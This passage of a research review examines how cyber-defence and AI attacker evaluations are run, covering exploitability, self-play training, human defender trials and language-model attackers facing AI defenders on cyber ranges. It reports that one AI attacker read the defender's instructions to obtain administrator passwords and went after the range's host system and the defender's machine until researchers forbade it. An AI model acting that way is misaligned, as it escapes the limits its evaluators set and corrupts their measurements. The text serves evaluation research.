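The same applies to defenders. Hammar and colleagues call their CAGE 2 strategies optimal, but their model treats the built-in attackers as a fixed part of the environment. "Optimal" therefore means best against those scripted attackers, and the model does not include an attacker that adapts to the defence.

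### Best response and exploitability

The best response to a defender is the attacker that does the most damage to it. Exploitability is the amount an attacker gains by switching to that best response from whatever it is doing now:

E(*d*) = max over *a* of U(*a*, *d*) − U(*a*₀, *d*)

U(*a*, *d*) is the average damage that attacker *a* does to defender *d*, and *a*₀ is the attacker's current strategy, for example B-line.

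The figures below are invented. They give the average damage that a scripted attacker and two learned attackers, P and Q, do to two defenders. The scripted attacker is the current strategy.

| Defender | Scripted | P | Q | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 60 | 20 | 60 − 10 = 50 |
| Y | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 − 20 = 10 |

X loses half as many points to the scripted attacker as Y does, so it would win a competition that used only that attacker. But an attacker facing X can gain 50 points by switching to P, while the best switch against Y gains only 10.

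The defending side can do slightly better than always playing Y by choosing at random before each game, playing X in 20 per cent of games and Y in the rest. P then does 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 20 = 28 points of damage, and Q does 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 30 = 28. No other mixture of X and Y has a lower worst case. If the attacking side plays P in 20 per cent of games and Q in the rest, it does 28 points of damage to either defender. Neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, so this pair of mixtures is a Nash equilibrium.

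Published exploitability figures use different baselines. If the baseline is the attacker's current strategy, the mixed defender's exploitability is 10 when that strategy is the script (28 − 18) and zero when it is the equilibrium mixture. McDonald instead subtracts the best worst case that any defender can achieve, which is 28 here, so X scores 32, Y scores 2 and the mixture scores zero. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, apply the term to a pair of strategies and take the larger of the gains that attacker and defender could each make by switching.

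### Training both sides at once

A frozen defender can't react to the weaknesses an attacker finds. Letting both sides learn, either together or in turns, addresses this, but each side then adapts only to its opponent's latest strategy and can forget how to handle earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, two such learners would cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back without getting any better.

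McDonald found the same kind of cycle in a small CybORG game. It begins when Red has gained ordinary access to the operational server:

1. Red learns to escalate its privileges at once.
2. Blue learns to restore the server immediately, so the escalation fails.
3. Red learns to keep exploiting the server instead, and Blue loses a point for every Restore.
4. If Blue stops restoring, escalation works again.

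Any fixed choice by either side has a counter, so the stable solution is for both to choose at random with the right probabilities. A defender trained at one point in the cycle of counters can do very well against the current attacker and fail against the previous one. An evaluator who keeps only the last attacker from such a training run may also discard a better one.

Shahid, Ishum and colleagues (2025) trained both an attacker and a defender in a simulator of password-guessing attacks, where one side's gain is the other's loss (*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Offensive and Defensive Agents in a Simulated Zero-Sum Network Environment*). Stable learning depended heavily on the rewards and the training schedule. Effective traps and a defender with a good view of the network greatly reduced successful attacks.

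### Keeping a pool of past opponents

To prevent forgetting, researchers save every earlier opponent and train against the whole collection. In fictitious play with a pool, the method McDonald used, each new attacker plays every game against a randomly chosen past defender, and new defenders train the same way against past attackers. A strategy that beats only the latest opponent then gains little. But as the pool grows, the other side takes longer to learn from each new opponent, which makes up 10 per cent of the training games in a pool of ten but only 2 per cent in a pool of 50.

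Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) choose the mixture more carefully:

1. Play every attacker in the pool against every defender and record the average scores.
2. Solve the resulting table for an equilibrium, as in the example above.
3. Train a new attacker against the defenders' mixture and a new defender against the attackers' mixture, and add both to the pool.
4. Repeat until neither new agent does better than the existing mixture.

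Filling in the table takes a lot of computation. With 20 attackers and 20 defenders, it has 400 entries, and adding one agent to each side adds 41 more. At 1,000 games per entry, that means 41,000 more games just to measure the scores. Lanier and colleagues note that in all the main cyber gyms, including CybORG, CyberBattleSim and FARLAND, evaluating a pairing requires running the simulator.

Their own method plays only some of the pairings and predicts the rest with a model trained on all earlier results. It prioritizes pairings that the equilibrium is likely to use and that the model is unsure about. This works because many errors are harmless. If the equilibrium never uses a certain attacker, misjudging how defenders do against it can't make the chosen defence any worse against the attackers that the equilibrium does use. On two cyber-defence simulators, the method found the least exploitable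 equilibria at the smallest budgets. The guarantee still covers only attackers in the pool, so a new kind of attacker could still beat the resulting defence.

Training the new agents also takes time. *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents* (Palmer, Swaby and colleagues, 2025) uses the double oracle algorithm, which also has attackers and defenders repeatedly learn best responses to each other, and adds potential-based rewards to speed up training. The designer gives every state of the game a value, and the agent receives a bonus equal to the change in value when it moves between states. The bonuses cancel out if the agent returns to a state it has already visited, so they guide the agent without biasing it towards a different goal, as other dense rewards can.

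*PoolFlip* (2025) applies PSRO to a game in which players try to take over a resource by stealth and reports that the resulting defenders are more robust against varied opponents.

### One hundred generations in CybORG

McDonald's game lasts 12 turns and involves five machines. Both sides share one score, which Red tries to raise and Blue tries to lower. McDonald ran fictitious play for 100 generations, once to find a good defender and once to find a good attacker. Each new policy needed more than 100,000 games to train, and a generation typically took about half an hour on one computer.

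McDonald then picked the best defender and the best attacker and trained new opponents against each alone. The table shows Red's mean score over 1,000 games per pairing. A "specialist" is an agent trained only against the pool-trained agent on the other side.

| Defender | Pool-trained attacker | Specialist attacker | Random attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool-trained | 4.79 | 5.38 | 0.03 |
| Specialist | 4.02 | 4.98 | 0.03 |
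| Random | 15.43 | 12.24 | 4.06 |

The specialist attacker, trained only against the pool-trained defender, scored just 0.59 points, or 12 per cent, more than the pool-trained attacker. Its score was also close to the 5.39 that the strongest attacker in the pool had scored against the same defender. McDonald concludes that both pool-trained agents closely approximate optimal play.

The table suggests they are still some way from it. At least one attacker scores 5.38 points against the pool-trained defender, while at least one defender holds the pool-trained attacker to 4.02. With optimal play on both sides these two figures should be equal, as in the invented example, where both are 28. The gap of 1.36 points is more than a quarter of the 4.79 scored when the two agents play each other. Part of it may come from the agents' limited memory, since they choose actions from a summary of the current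 situation. McDonald's measure of exploitability can't show the gap, because it treats the best agent found on each side as the zero point.

The specialist defender does at least as well as the pool-trained one against all three attackers, but McDonald didn't train an attacker against the specialist, so it may only look like the better defender. In the invented example, X would also look better than Y if nobody had found P.

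Competitive training also exposed flaws in the game. The trained defender had 16 actions, but only seven mattered. It never gave priority to the Analyse action because the alerts it received automatically were enough. An AI attacker in that game would therefore face a defender that almost never investigates, however well the defender had been trained.

### What a negative exploitability means

In a poster, Miles reports two tests of a BAE Systems framework that trains successive generations of attackers and defenders. The poster calls the method multiple response oracles, a name that Palmer and colleagues also use for their extension of the double oracle algorithm. The finished defender chooses at random among a group of policies, with probabilities set by the equilibrium. Both tests evaluated the defender, with the attacker as its opponent.

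| Simulator | How the attacker learned | Initial exploitability | Final exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 2 | PPO | 39.52 | −12.50 |
| PrimAITE | Genetic algorithm | 0.01938 | 0.0036 |

PrimAITE is another simulator used in British defence research. The two simulators score games on different scales, so their exploitability figures are not comparable.

An initial exploitability of 39.52 is substantial for CAGE 2. If it refers to a 100-turn game, it is more than twice what the competition's winner lost to either built-in attacker. It is still only about 3 per cent of what an undefended network loses to B-line.

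The final figure, −12.50, means that the newly trained attacker did 12.5 points worse than the one it was supposed to improve on. True exploitability can't be negative, because an attacker can always keep its current strategy and gain nothing. According to the poster's footnote, a value of zero or below means that Red was unable to find a best response, and this is the desired outcome.

That outcome has two possible causes. The defender may have become very hard to exploit, or PPO may have failed to find a weakness that was still there. A search can test only some of the possible attackers, so the strongest one it finds gives a lower bound on exploitability:

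U(*best attacker found*, *d*) − U(*a*₀, *d*) ≤ E(*d*)

In the invented example, a search that found Q but missed P would put X's exploitability at 10 instead of 50. The poster describes the CAGE 2 result as a 132 per cent reduction, but an even worse attacker would have made the reduction look larger.

The baseline may also have changed, because Miles measures the attacker's gain over its current methods. If the framework had already produced strong attackers by the end, a new attacker had less room to improve, even against a defender that still lost many points. The poster gives neither the absolute losses nor the number of training attempts, so it is hard to tell how much safer the defender became.

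The PrimAITE percentage is smaller, at 81 per cent, but easier to interpret. The final figure is still positive, so the genetic algorithm found an attacker that improved on the current one, but it gained less than before. How much a better search would have gained is unknown.

Research on the board game Diplomacy shows that the choice of search can affect how exploitable an agent appears. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) used both a quick search for exploiting strategies and the best exploiters the researchers could find. Two of its methods produced agents that were less exploitable than an earlier one according to the quick search, but the results with the strongest exploiters were less clear. The paper also warns that low exploitability under a limited search doesn't prove skill, because players could follow moves agreed in advance, unite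 against anyone who deviates, and still be weak at the game.

It makes sense to test the search on a defender with a known weakness. In CAGE 2, for example, CardiffUni's winning defender did far worse when the Meander attacker skipped half its turns. A search that can't find a comparable loss against that defender is too weak to show that another defender is safe.

The lower bound also depends on accurate average scores. If researchers test many attackers over a few games each and report the highest score, luck can push that score above the attacker's true average. McDonald's comparison within the pool used 50 games per pairing, so the later test over 1,000 games was a useful correction.

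### Evolving both populations

Coevolution keeps one population of attackers and one of defenders. Members of each population play against the other, the ones with better scores survive, and small random changes to them produce the next generation. This can explore many strategies at once, but each score depends on the opposing population, so attackers' scores can fall either because the attackers got worse or because the defenders got better.

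In *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*, Hemberg, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared evolving both sides in CAGE 4 with evolving only one. Each population had ten members, and the researchers ran six trials. Some agents used a table of action probabilities, like the challenge's built-in attacker. Others were short programs built from rules such as "if Red has root access, choose this action".

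When only the defenders evolved, against an attacker with the same action probabilities as the built-in one, the first, randomly generated population always contained a defender with a perfect score of zero, so later generations could not improve on it. This short test against a scripted attacker therefore couldn't distinguish a good defender from a lucky one. It doesn't show that CAGE 4 is easy, because the games lasted only 75 turns instead of 500 and the researchers ran each evaluation twice.

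Attackers that evolved against a fixed scripted defender kept improving. Those written as programs scored roughly ten times as high as those that used probability tables. The built-in attacker may therefore be weak partly because of its format, and better probabilities might not help it much. Attackers scored lower when a language model edited the programs than when the programs were changed at random.

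When both sides evolved, their scores were lower and fluctuated more than when one side evolved against a fixed opponent. This could reflect an arms race in which each side keeps undoing the other's progress, or a cycle in which neither side improves overall. Playing later attackers against earlier defenders, and against defenders from separate runs, would help distinguish the two. Hemberg and colleagues list the lack of any test outside the training population as a limitation.

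### Whether learned attackers are stronger in general

Learned attackers often do more damage than scripted ones to the defender they trained against, but not always. In the CAGE 2 test from the Frazer-Nash poster, the final learned attacker did worse than the existing attackers against the defender it had trained on.

There is less evidence for general strength. In McDonald's table, the specialist attacker outscores the pool-trained one against the defender it trained on but scores 21 per cent less against a random defender. Both scores against the random defender include points it loses through its own mistakes. Five of its 16 actions are Restores, so it should lose about 12 × 5/16 = 3.75 points per game whatever the attacker does. Without those points, the specialist does about 27 per cent less damage than the pool-trained attacker. Training against one opponent seems to have made the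 specialist worse at exploiting a random defender's mistakes.

On the other hand, the specialist attacker also outscored the pool-trained attacker (4.98 versus 4.02) against the specialist defender, which the specialist attacker had never faced. That comparison is unfair to the pool-trained attacker, because the specialist defender had trained to stop it. The table includes no scripted attacker, so it can't show whether either learned attacker would outscore B-line or Meander against an unfamiliar defender.

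I suspect a pool-trained attacker is usually the better general opponent, and a specialist is the better test of one defender. But McDonald's game is tiny, and training with a varied pool doesn't guarantee varied strategies. To test general strength, researchers would need to run scripted, specialist and pool-trained attackers against the same competent defenders, none of which appeared in training.

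Interpreting an AI attacker's score also requires accounting for practice. McDonald's attackers each needed at least 138,000 games to learn, while an AI system in a dangerous-capability evaluation may get only one attempt against a defender it has never seen. An AI system that scores below the learned attacker could therefore be considerably skilled. A real intruder usually can't practise on the target's own security team either, but might be able to buy the same defensive software and rehearse against a private copy.

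## Human defenders and tests on emulated networks

The opponents described so far are all programs playing inside a simulator or a small game. A few experiments come closer to real conditions by using human players or real software on virtual machines. Most of these test defenders, and the ones that test attackers leave out the defence.

### People against B-line and Meander

For *Learning About Simulated Adversaries from Human Defenders using Interactive Cyber-Defense Games*, Prebot, Du and Gonzalez (2023) turned a CAGE scenario into a browser game and had 120 people defend its network. They recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and most participants were not security professionals. Only 12 had more than five years' experience in network operations and security and also held a master's degree or higher in a related field.

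The game is simpler than CAGE 2. The network has seven machines, the defender has no decoys, and no simulated users set off false alarms. After a quiz, a video and two short practice games, each person played seven games of 25 turns against one randomly assigned attacker. They had no time limit, and each point lost reduced their bonus by half a cent.

| Mean per game | Against B-line | Against Meander |
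|---|---|---|
| Points lost with no defence | 160 | 100 |
| Points lost by participants | 56.1 | 34.8 |
| Loss avoided | 65% | 65% |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Turns taken to recover the server | 2.75 | 1.31 |

People lost more points to B-line, as Prebot and colleagues had predicted. But B-line also does more damage when nobody defends, and people did equally well against both attackers relative to that damage. Results varied widely, with a standard deviation against B-line (50.7 points) nearly as large as the mean. Heuristic Restore, the script that restores machines on alert, avoided 80 to 84 per cent of the loss in CAGE 2. Those games were longer and the network was larger, so this doesn't show that the script is better than a person.

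Over the seven games, participants' losses to B-line fell, but losses to Meander did not change significantly. Participants became no faster at recovering the server, so they must have learned to stop B-line earlier. Prebot and colleagues attribute this to B-line's predictability. Participants who more often acted before the attacker's next move also lost fewer points. Even with practice, the B-line group only reached about the level of the Meander group. Like the trained defenders in CAGE 2, the participants seem to have learned a particular opponent's route.

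Participants with more of a security background lost slightly more points (a rank correlation of 0.27) and used Analyse more often. Investigating alerts makes sense in a real job, where most are false, but it probably wastes a turn in this game, which has no false alarms. We therefore can't infer from the trial how B-line or Meander would fare against professionals with their usual tools.

*Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game* (Du, Prebot and Gonzalez, 2024) compared the same 120 people with a program meant to imitate human learning. The program stores each situation it meets, its action and the result. To choose a move, it recalls similar situations and picks the action with the best expected result, giving more weight to memories that are easier to recall. Forty copies played 2,000 games in each condition. Like the people, they started out worse against B-line and improved more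 against it, but the people learned more efficiently. The comparison covers only average scores, not individual decisions. Neither study ran a competition winner such as CardiffUni's defender on the seven-machine network, so we don't know how people compare with the strongest automated defenders.

People only defended in both studies and in the Swedish trial described below, so none of these experiments tested human attackers against the gyms' automated defenders. That test would address evasion most directly, because it would show whether a defender that contains B-line can also contain someone who gets suspicious of a decoy, waits, or tries another route. It would also give evaluators a human score to compare with an AI attacker's. The browser game already exists, so letting people play the attacker instead of the defender looks like a fairly small change.

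### Running a simulated attacker on real software

An agent trained in a simulator outputs abstract choices such as "exploit this machine". To run it on virtual machines, researchers need software that turns each choice into real commands and converts the results into observations in the format it was trained on.

*Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an emulator for CybORG that runs on Amazon's cloud service and keeps actions consistent with the simulation. But Janisch, Pevný and Lisý (2023) report in *NASimEmu* that CybORG's developers never published the emulator and confirmed by email that they had stopped working on it. Evaluators therefore can't use it to check how B-line or Meander would perform against real software.

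Li, Fayad and Taylor (2021), in *CyGIL*, built a working version for attackers at Canada's defence research agency. Each turn has four steps:

1. The agent picks an attack technique, for example extracting passwords from a machine's memory.
2. CALDERA, an open-source attack tool from the American research organisation MITRE, fills in details such as addresses and passwords. It then sends the command to malware already planted on the network.
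3. The malware runs the command on a real Windows or Linux system.
4. The software extracts facts from the output and gives the agent a table, mostly of zeros and ones, showing what it has found.

The agent doesn't receive the actual passwords or addresses, so a changed username can't affect its choices. In the harder of two test games, it began with a foothold on one of nine machines and had to take over the domain controller, the server that manages accounts for the whole network. It learned an efficient sequence of actions from scratch, but moving to another machine could take up to two minutes and often failed.

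Li, El Rami and colleagues (2023) generated a simulator from the emulator's logs to speed up training (*Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents*). For each pair of observation and action, the simulator counts how often each result followed. An exploit that worked in three of ten attempts under the same conditions works 30 per cent of the time in the simulator. When the agent tries something that isn't in the logs, the simulator returns the most likely result, which for an attacker is usually that nothing changes.

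Training took between 7 and 20 days in the emulator but 6 to 26 minutes on average in the simulator. Ten days of random play did not produce enough data to build a useful simulator, because random play rarely reaches the later stages of an attack. Li and colleagues therefore alternated between using a partly trained agent to collect better logs and using those logs to improve the simulator. The whole process took about a day and a half, and the final attacker followed the best route in all 50 test runs on the emulator.

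That is good evidence that the translation works and that the attacker can carry out a real sequence of commands. But the logs came from the same network the attacker was tested on, and nobody was defending it. The 50 successes therefore don't show whether the attacker can evade a defender.

Moving an attacker to an unfamiliar environment is harder. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) trained attackers in one simulator, CyberWheel, and ran them in another, NetSecGame, after translating the observations and actions. One attacker's win rate fell from 99.1 to 47.4 per cent. The win rate of another, which used a neural network to make the two simulators' observations look alike, fell from 60.5 to 45.2 per cent. A very high score in one simulator may therefore partly measure how well an attacker fits that simulator.

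Saika and colleagues also report that their transferred attackers resemble one built for an emulated network. They compared how often each attacker uses each type of action, on a scale where zero means identical proportions. Translation reduced the difference from 0.111 to about 0.086. But two attackers can use scans and exploits in the same proportions and still differ in whether they target the right machines in the right order. Saika and colleagues leave full tests on the emulator for future work.

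### What simulators leave out

Some simplifications help the attacker. In Janisch and colleagues' simulator, an exploit works whenever the target runs the matching service, although a real service may be patched or set up differently. Saika and colleagues add that results on real systems can arrive late or only indirectly, so an attacker may have to choose its next step before it knows whether the last one worked.

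Other simulator errors put the attacker at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues note that a real red team may have more than ten ways to discover machines on a network, while a simulator typically offers one. An AI attacker that knows which method is least likely to be noticed can't use that knowledge in the simulator. Because some errors raise an attacker's simulated score and others lower it, an evaluator can't correct the score just by assuming that reality is harder.

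### Automated and human defenders on 37 virtual machines

The most informative test of defenders on real software is a Swedish study, *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained defenders in a simulator and ran them on a network of 37 virtual machines. They found that earlier tests of this kind had all used fewer than ten. An automated tool called Lore attacked the network for two hours at a time. In its "guided" setting it targeted only machines on the fastest path to a payroll server, and in its "exploratory" setting it chose targets more randomly.

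Every 30 seconds the defender could shut down a machine or cut it off from other parts of the network. The researchers compared two learned defenders, a script that responded to every alert, and no defence at all. Five people with experience in log analysis did the same job, using a standard log dashboard and a simple web form. Three faced the guided attacker and two faced the exploratory one.

The table shows mean costs while simulated users were working on the network. "Damage" is the cost of machines the attacker took over, and "disruption" is the cost of machines the defender shut down or isolated.

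| Defender | Exploratory: damage | Exploratory: disruption | Guided: damage | Guided: disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,875 | 0 | 2,883 | 0 |
| Script | 2,050 | 10,107 | 1,479 | 8,046 |
| Learned | 1,815 | 12,456 | 1,435 | 11,770 |
| Learned, trained with false alerts | 3,032 | 5,565 | 1,655 | 4,157 |
| People | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,141 | 815 |

Human defenders had far lower total costs than any automated defender, but against the guided attacker even their total cost was slightly higher than that of doing nothing (2,956 versus 2,883). Training with false and missed alerts helped the learned defender a lot, and the version trained without them did worse than the scripted defender in every condition.

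The ranking changes in the damage columns, which are what someone testing an attacker would mainly look at. The learned defender trained without false alerts held the exploratory attacker to the same damage as human defenders did and stopped more of the guided attack, but it did so by shutting down or isolating much of the network. A defender loses 5 points for each step that an ordinary office computer is off, so shutting one down by mistake at the start of a two-hour session would lose it about 1,200 points, more than all the disruption human defenders caused. Few organisations would tolerate a defender this disruptive, so an AI attacker's loss to it is weak evidence that the attacker would also lose to a real security team.

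False alerts also help the attacker. Against the guided attacker, ordinary user activity roughly doubled the total cost for the scripted defender and for the learned defender trained without false alerts. Most of the increase was disruption, but damage rose too. Nyberg and colleagues suggest that Lore gained time while the defenders handled false alerts. An AI attacker could benefit in the same way without trying to hide.

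Five people are too few for a precise comparison, and people with experience with logs are not necessarily professional incident responders. Because Lore is an automated tool, the trial also doesn't show how any of these defenders would handle a skilled human attacker.

### How the test itself can go wrong

Nyberg and colleagues also published a list of their technical problems, several of which would have distorted a test of an attacker:

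- Some shutdown commands never ran because a queue was full, but the defender assumed that they had worked.
- An early version of the isolation command also cut the machine off from the log server, so the defender could no longer see what happened there.
- Simulated users switched machines back on after the defender had shut them down.
- The software never matched any event to one type of attack step, connections to other parts of the network, so the defenders missed every one.
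- The attacker's entry machine had no monitoring software, by mistake, so defenders could neither see activity there nor remove the attacker from it.

The most serious fault was in the attacker, Lore, which did not work properly for a number of rounds while the researchers thought the defenders were blocking it. They found out only when they ran the attack with no defender and it still did badly. After that, they began each day with an undefended attack. Anyone testing an AI attacker needs the same check, because a broken attacker and a strong defence can produce the same poor results.

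### The British test on physical equipment

The Dstl-funded research programme that produced the CAGE 2 exploitability figures has also tested a learned defender on physical equipment. The team trained the defender, called the Virtual Incident Response Analyst (VIRA), in a simulator that sorts alerts into a fixed set of categories, which is meant to let VIRA move between networks. They then connected it to a testbed of servers, laptops, sensors and a small robot, and attacked the testbed.

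The team reported VIRA's responses to three stages of the attack and judged them all suitable and comparable to those of a human defender. When the attacker set up a channel for controlling a machine, VIRA dismissed the alert and then blocked the connection. It did the same when the attacker tried to guess passwords for a remote login. When the attacker scanned the network, VIRA blocked the type of traffic involved.

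This shows that a defender trained in simulation can read real alerts and block real traffic quickly. It is much weaker evidence of how strong the defender is, because the reported results include no success rate, no count of missed attacks and no scores from people defending the same equipment. All three stages are also fairly noisy, and VIRA acted only after other software had raised an alert, so it could not have responded to an attacker that avoided triggering alerts.

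The programme directly compared a learned defender with human expertise only once, in a simulator. The defender faced a simple denial-of-service attack, which tries to make a system unavailable, and did better than rules written with a security expert in only about half of cases. By 2024, none of the programme's trained defenders had successfully protected a network of more than about 20 machines.

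*Training Automated Defense Strategies Using Graph-based Cyber Attack Simulations* (2023) warns that the attacks a defender trains against may be unrealistic even if the model of the network is accurate. Testing on real equipment doesn't remove that problem. To find out whether VIRA can stop an evasive intruder, the team would need to have a skilled person or an AI system attack it repeatedly, changing tactics after each failure.

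## AI attackers facing active defence in realistic ranges and real incidents

Attackers built on language models can read an error message, write their own code and try another route, which the CAGE scripts cannot do. Most tests of these attackers still take place on undefended cyber ranges (practice networks of real machines). A few tests from 2026 add some opposition, and unlike the CAGE challenges, they mostly evaluate the attacker.

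### Results without a defender

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacker on the same networks with and without defenders. The attacker gets a starting address and standard security-testing tools, but no network map or passwords. On some networks it has to find flags, pieces of text planted on the target machines as proof of access. On others, the researchers count the machines it fully controls.

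The team tried three models as attackers, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could sustain a long intrusion. In Dante, a commercial training lab with 15 machines, its best verified result was 14 of 27 flags in about eight hours. One run reached 19, but the agent had looked up published solutions. On MHBench, an open-source collection of eight networks, Opus 4.6 captured 67 of 164 flags in one-hour sessions, including every flag on four small and medium networks.

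The UK's AI Security Institute tested the same model on a longer attack. Its range, The Last Ones, simulates the takeover of a company network in 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in three of its ten attempts. With so few attempts, the 95 per cent interval for its success rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent.

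The range has no active defenders or defensive software, and a model is not penalised for setting off alerts, so the results don't measure how well Mythos Preview could avoid detection. The AI Security Institute concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but the institute is not sure whether it could attack well-defended ones. The institute expects undefended ranges to stop distinguishing between the strongest models. It planned to build ranges with active monitoring, software that detects attacks on individual machines, and real-time incident response.

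### Adding AI defenders to two small networks

On two of the MHBench networks, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues added defenders that used either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that organisations can run on their own hardware. The attacker was always Opus 4.6, and the table shows how many flags it captured in an hour.

| Defence | Network of 6 machines | Network of 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
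| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent protecting one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30, depending on the machine |
| A separate agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent with full control of every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The results for the two defender models never differed by more than one flag.

Protecting a single machine achieved little, because the attacker could use another with the same weakness. On the larger network, one defender guarded a database that the attacker never reached, and the attacker captured 20 flags, the same number as with no defender. The paper still gives that defender a 33 per cent success rate, because its measure includes the ten flags that the attacker also missed without a defender.

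The complete blocks depended on the defenders' speed. Without opposition, the attacker needed 22 to 29 minutes to capture its first flag, while the defenders finished their initial work on the machines in 3 to 15 minutes. On the larger network, the defenders set every machine's firewall to refuse traffic by default, which made every server unreachable.

That would be a serious outage in a real company, but the study counted only flags, so the defenders weren't penalised for it. The Swedish trial by Nyberg and colleagues did penalise defenders for disruption. The zeros in the table are weak evidence about evasion, since even an attacker that is never detected can't capture flags from a server that nobody can reach.

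### Adding AI defenders to two larger networks

The team also used two networks from CYBER RANGES, a company whose staff co-wrote the paper. One models a technology company, and the other models a healthcare provider and a government agency. The defender had a 30-minute head start, a map of the network, administrator passwords and access to the monitoring tools.

| Network | Defender | Duration | Machines taken over | Time to first detection |
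|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None, first session | 5 h 4 min | 6 of 13 | – |
| Company | None, second session | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 | – |
| Company | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 | About 2 hours |
| Company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 | About 20 minutes |
| Two organisations | None, four sessions | About 48 h in total | 3, 8, 3 and 16 | – |
| Two organisations | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 | 32 minutes |
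| Two organisations | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 | Never |

The last undefended session reached 16 machines because the attacker found some outside the planned 15.

On the company network, the Opus 4.6 defender changed the passwords for all user accounts but left the monitoring system's factory passwords in place. The attacker got in through the monitoring system and took over the domain, though it needed three times as long as in the faster undefended session. The alias2-mini defender noticed suspicious activity much sooner, but this had no visible effect on the result. It removed malware left over from an earlier intrusion but changed no passwords, and after four hours it locked itself out by mistake.

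Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues credit the Opus 4.6 defender with a 45 per cent reduction in machines lost, from 11 to 6. The figure of 11 comes from one of two undefended sessions. The other also ended with six machines lost, although some of its workstations had crashed. With one run per defender, the longer time to takeover is probably better evidence that the defence helped than the number of machines lost.

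The contrast on the second network also looks larger than it was. Without a defender, the attacker needed four sessions totalling about 48 hours to take over the whole network, while the defended runs ended after five to seven hours because the attacker was making no progress. A fairer comparison is with the first undefended session, which lasted about four hours and reached three machines, while the defended runs reached none.

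There is still good evidence that the Opus 4.6 defender stopped an attack on that network. It detected the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the next six hours trying to get back in and failed. The attacker in the alias2-mini run also failed, but that defender had put its firewall rules on its own machine and watched the wrong part of the network. Existing strong passwords and limits on login attempts stopped the attacker. Both runs scored zero, so an evaluator who saw only the scores would have credited both defenders equally.

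The paper's summary gives the attacker's success rate against defenders as 0 to 55 per cent. The upper figure seems to come from dividing the six machines lost with the Opus 4.6 defender by the 11 lost without it. The range leaves out the alias2-mini run, in which the attacker took 85 per cent of the company's machines, and the runs defending a single MHBench machine, in which the attacker still got 60 to 70 per cent of the flags.

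### Whether the attackers tried to stay hidden

The researchers told the attacker to work slowly and blend in with normal traffic, but it was noisy. On the network with two organisations, it set off 4,157 alerts in 32 minutes, about 130 a minute. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say their results therefore probably overestimate how well the defenders detect attacks. The experiment shows that an attentive AI defender can catch a very noisy attacker, but not how well it would do against a quiet one.

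Noisy attacks can still go undetected. The alias2-mini defender missed more than four hours of scanning and password guessing because it wasn't monitoring the affected part of the network.

The attacker also found ways around the test itself. In one run, attacker and defender shared a computer, and the attacker read the defender's instructions, which contained the administrator passwords. The researchers then moved them to separate machines. When defenders blocked its intended targets, the attacker turned to the system hosting the range and to the defender's machine, until the researchers explicitly ruled these out. Without the full logs, an evaluator could have mistaken the password theft for skill at beating the defence.

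The same model can play both attacker and defender. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the defence improves along with the attack and the test stays hard. It is also a drawback for dangerous-capability evaluations, because the scores can hide an attacker's progress. If next year's attacker scores the same against next year's defender, it may still have become much more dangerous to every organisation with older defences. Evaluators can avoid this by testing each new attacker against the same fixed defender.

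### Antivirus software, decoys and web filters

In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six AI systems on eight networks with 156 internal machines. Their testing software is called CAGE but is unrelated to the CAGE challenges. Some of the networks include antivirus software or honeypots, which are decoy services like those in CybORG. In a few, a simulated defender reacts to repeated failed logins or noisy scans.

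OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in the company's Codex coding tool, did best. After gaining a foothold, it completed 31.7 per cent of the tasks on average, and 46.3 per cent with specific hints about the weaknesses. The other five systems averaged about 6 to 15 per cent without hints. Each attempt ended after 500 steps or two hours.

These rates combine networks with different levels of defence, so they don't measure the effect of the defences. Measuring that effect would require also running the same networks with the defences switched off. The score depends only on which machines the attacker controls, so an alert affects it only if the simulated defender or the security software acts on the alert.

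The logs show that when antivirus software deleted a malicious file, some agents altered the file and regained access. But the agents triggered honeypots repeatedly and left warnings in the logs. They also wasted many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness, and 113 of the 156 machines play no part in the intended attacks. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents can adapt to a defence but can't yet operate quietly and with discipline.

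CAGE 4 can't test this kind of adaptation. At least one study has tried language-model attackers there, but they have to choose from the same actions as the scripts. They can't rewrite a file that antivirus software has blocked, because the simulator has no files of that kind. Even a large win over CAGE 4's scripted agents would therefore be evidence of planning within the game's rules, and only indirect evidence of skill at evading real security software.

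Another common obstacle is a web application firewall, which filters requests to a website according to fixed rules. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory put three vulnerable websites behind three different firewalls and gave each model five attempts per site.

The report contradicts itself about the result. Its text says that no model got past any of the filters, but its results table credits MiniMax-M2.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with one success in three. The overall scores in the same table add up only if those successes count. GPT-5.2's total, for example, is

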